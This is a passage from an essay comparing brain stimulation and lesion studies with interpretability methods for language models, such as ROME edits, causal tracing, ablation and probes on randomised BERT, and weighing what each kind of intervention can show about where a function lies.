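Most of the practical differences between brains and models make a claim about location easier to test in a model. A researcher can read every weight and subtract the old matrix from the new one to see exactly what an edit changed. By contrast, Uytiepo and colleagues needed electron microscopy to reconstruct the connections in a small piece of a mouse's hippocampus. But reading a model's weights does not show what they do, which is why Boglioni and colleagues had to control the training.

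A language model's run can also be repeated exactly, whereas a monkey's brain is never in quite the same state twice, so an experimenter who stimulates it has to average over many trials. When a researcher runs a model twice on the same prompt, with and without an intervention, the intervention must account for the whole difference between the runs. But the result applies only to that prompt, and causal tracing can point to a different layer when the wording changes.

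Researchers can also try an intervention at every layer or attention head of a language model, whereas Penfield could stimulate only the parts of the brain that the operation exposed. Hase and colleagues needed this freedom to show that edits work almost everywhere in GPT-J. But testing so many places increases the risk of chance findings. If someone tests all 1,024 heads of a model for an effect that none of them has, using a 5% significance threshold, about 51 heads will appear to have it.

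The way researchers find edits, however, makes success less informative. An experimenter with an electrode chooses a site, a current and a pattern of pulses. For a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, an algorithm adjusts 1,600 numbers until the model gives the desired answer. When current at a site in MT shifted a monkey's judgement in the direction that recordings had predicted, nobody had tuned the current to produce that shift, so the result was good evidence about the site. A successful edit is weaker evidence because it was optimised to succeed, which helps explain why random heads did so well in Wang and Veitch's experiment.

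Jazayeri and Afraz argue that if a perturbation outside the normal range changes behaviour in a specific, expected way, it suggests that the perturbed neurons contain the relevant signal and shows which features of their normal activity do not matter. This inference is reasonable for electrical current, which is unlikely to produce exactly the right behaviour by accident. An optimised vector can produce that behaviour through a pathway the language model does not otherwise use, so the inference is not safe there.

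ROME optimises its edit to fit the model. The nearest equivalent in the animal experiments is the training that taught monkeys to report a current in their inferotemporal cortex, although there the brain adapted to the current. In both cases, producing a behaviour by intervening at a place reveals little about what that place did before.

### Neuroscientists and AI researchers on each other's mistakes

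In March 2026, the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman used results from language models to criticise neuroscience. In The Transmitter's *Trading places*, he observes that neuroscientists increasingly build models that predict brain activity without explaining it, while machine-learning researchers have taken up stimulation, ablation and the search for circuits. The machine-learning researchers have run into the problems that these methods always had.

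Gershman uses the term "localization illusions" for interventions that wrongly tie part of a network to a function. The essay also mentions that edits have succeeded outside the part that researchers had identified, and that a complete account of a circuit may require exponentially many interventions. Gershman thinks these findings should worry people who expect neuroscience's methods to work on artificial networks, as well as those who expect them to work on brains.

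The argument is strongest where both fields infer location from a specific change in behaviour. If such a change does not establish location in a network that researchers can examine completely, it cannot be enough in a brain. But some illusions of location in language models come from optimising the intervention, and an ordinary electrode leaves little room for optimisation. The experiments in MT are therefore less vulnerable than the general warning suggests.

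Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, draw the comparison in the other direction. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity appeared related to the task. The researchers had deliberately tested a great many voxels without correcting for the number of tests, to show that this can produce false positives.

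Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT, an older language model. They replaced its trained weights with random ones, gave it 300 film reviews and trained a probe on its activity to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The probe classified them better than chance. The random network had learned nothing about films, but its activity still carried some information about which words it received, and the probe could learn to use that. Méloux and colleagues cite other work in which causal methods also produced explanations of random networks.

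They recommend repeating an analysis on a randomised copy of the model, and report that this removes some of the false findings from probes, but they call this check a very low bar. Correcting for multiple tests is enough to fix the salmon result, but they think the problem in AI is more fundamental, because several incompatible explanations can fit everything researchers measure. More data of the same kind would not show which one is right.

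Their main example from ablation is self-repair, which they attribute to redundant pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. This is only partly right, because a redundant pathway would contribute the same amount whether or not the other was there, whereas layer 20 contributed more after layer 18 was ablated. The ablations in the Chinchilla model also changed its behaviour on average. An experimenter recording from the intact model would detect a pathway that is already contributing but might miss one that becomes active only after the damage.

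### The case that the analogy adds little

The strongest results about editing do not depend on evidence from brains, and stimulation experiments in monkeys do not make them more certain. The two-layer model is simple algebra, and the tests by Hase and colleagues and by Boglioni and colleagues used only language models.

The inferences also fail for different reasons in the two fields. A transformer has no axons that carry spikes backwards to distant cells, and no arteries that determine which parts are damaged together. An ablated model cannot recover over several days, as a rat might.

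Marc Coutanche made a related objection in The Transmitter in November 2026, arguing that scientists should not call artificial networks "model organisms". Animals share an evolutionary history, which gives researchers a reason to expect a finding in one species to hold in another, but they have no such reason to expect it to hold in a network. The objection counts against using either brains or language models as evidence about the other.

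The analogy can make a method seem more reliable than it is. McGrath and colleagues mention the "appealing parallels" between ablation and standard methods in neuroscience, and cite a suggestion that ablation should be the gold standard of evidence in interpretability. But neuroscientists have spent decades documenting how lesion studies can lead to wrong conclusions.

That record is also the best reason to keep the comparison. It shows people working on language models many specific mistakes to look for, such as testing only one kind of behaviour or removing only one of two backups. Jazayeri and Afraz use geometry to state precisely the worry that an intervention creates a state the system never otherwise enters, and Shih and colleagues measured this in two models. But it took experiments on the models to find out whether they had the problem and how large it was.
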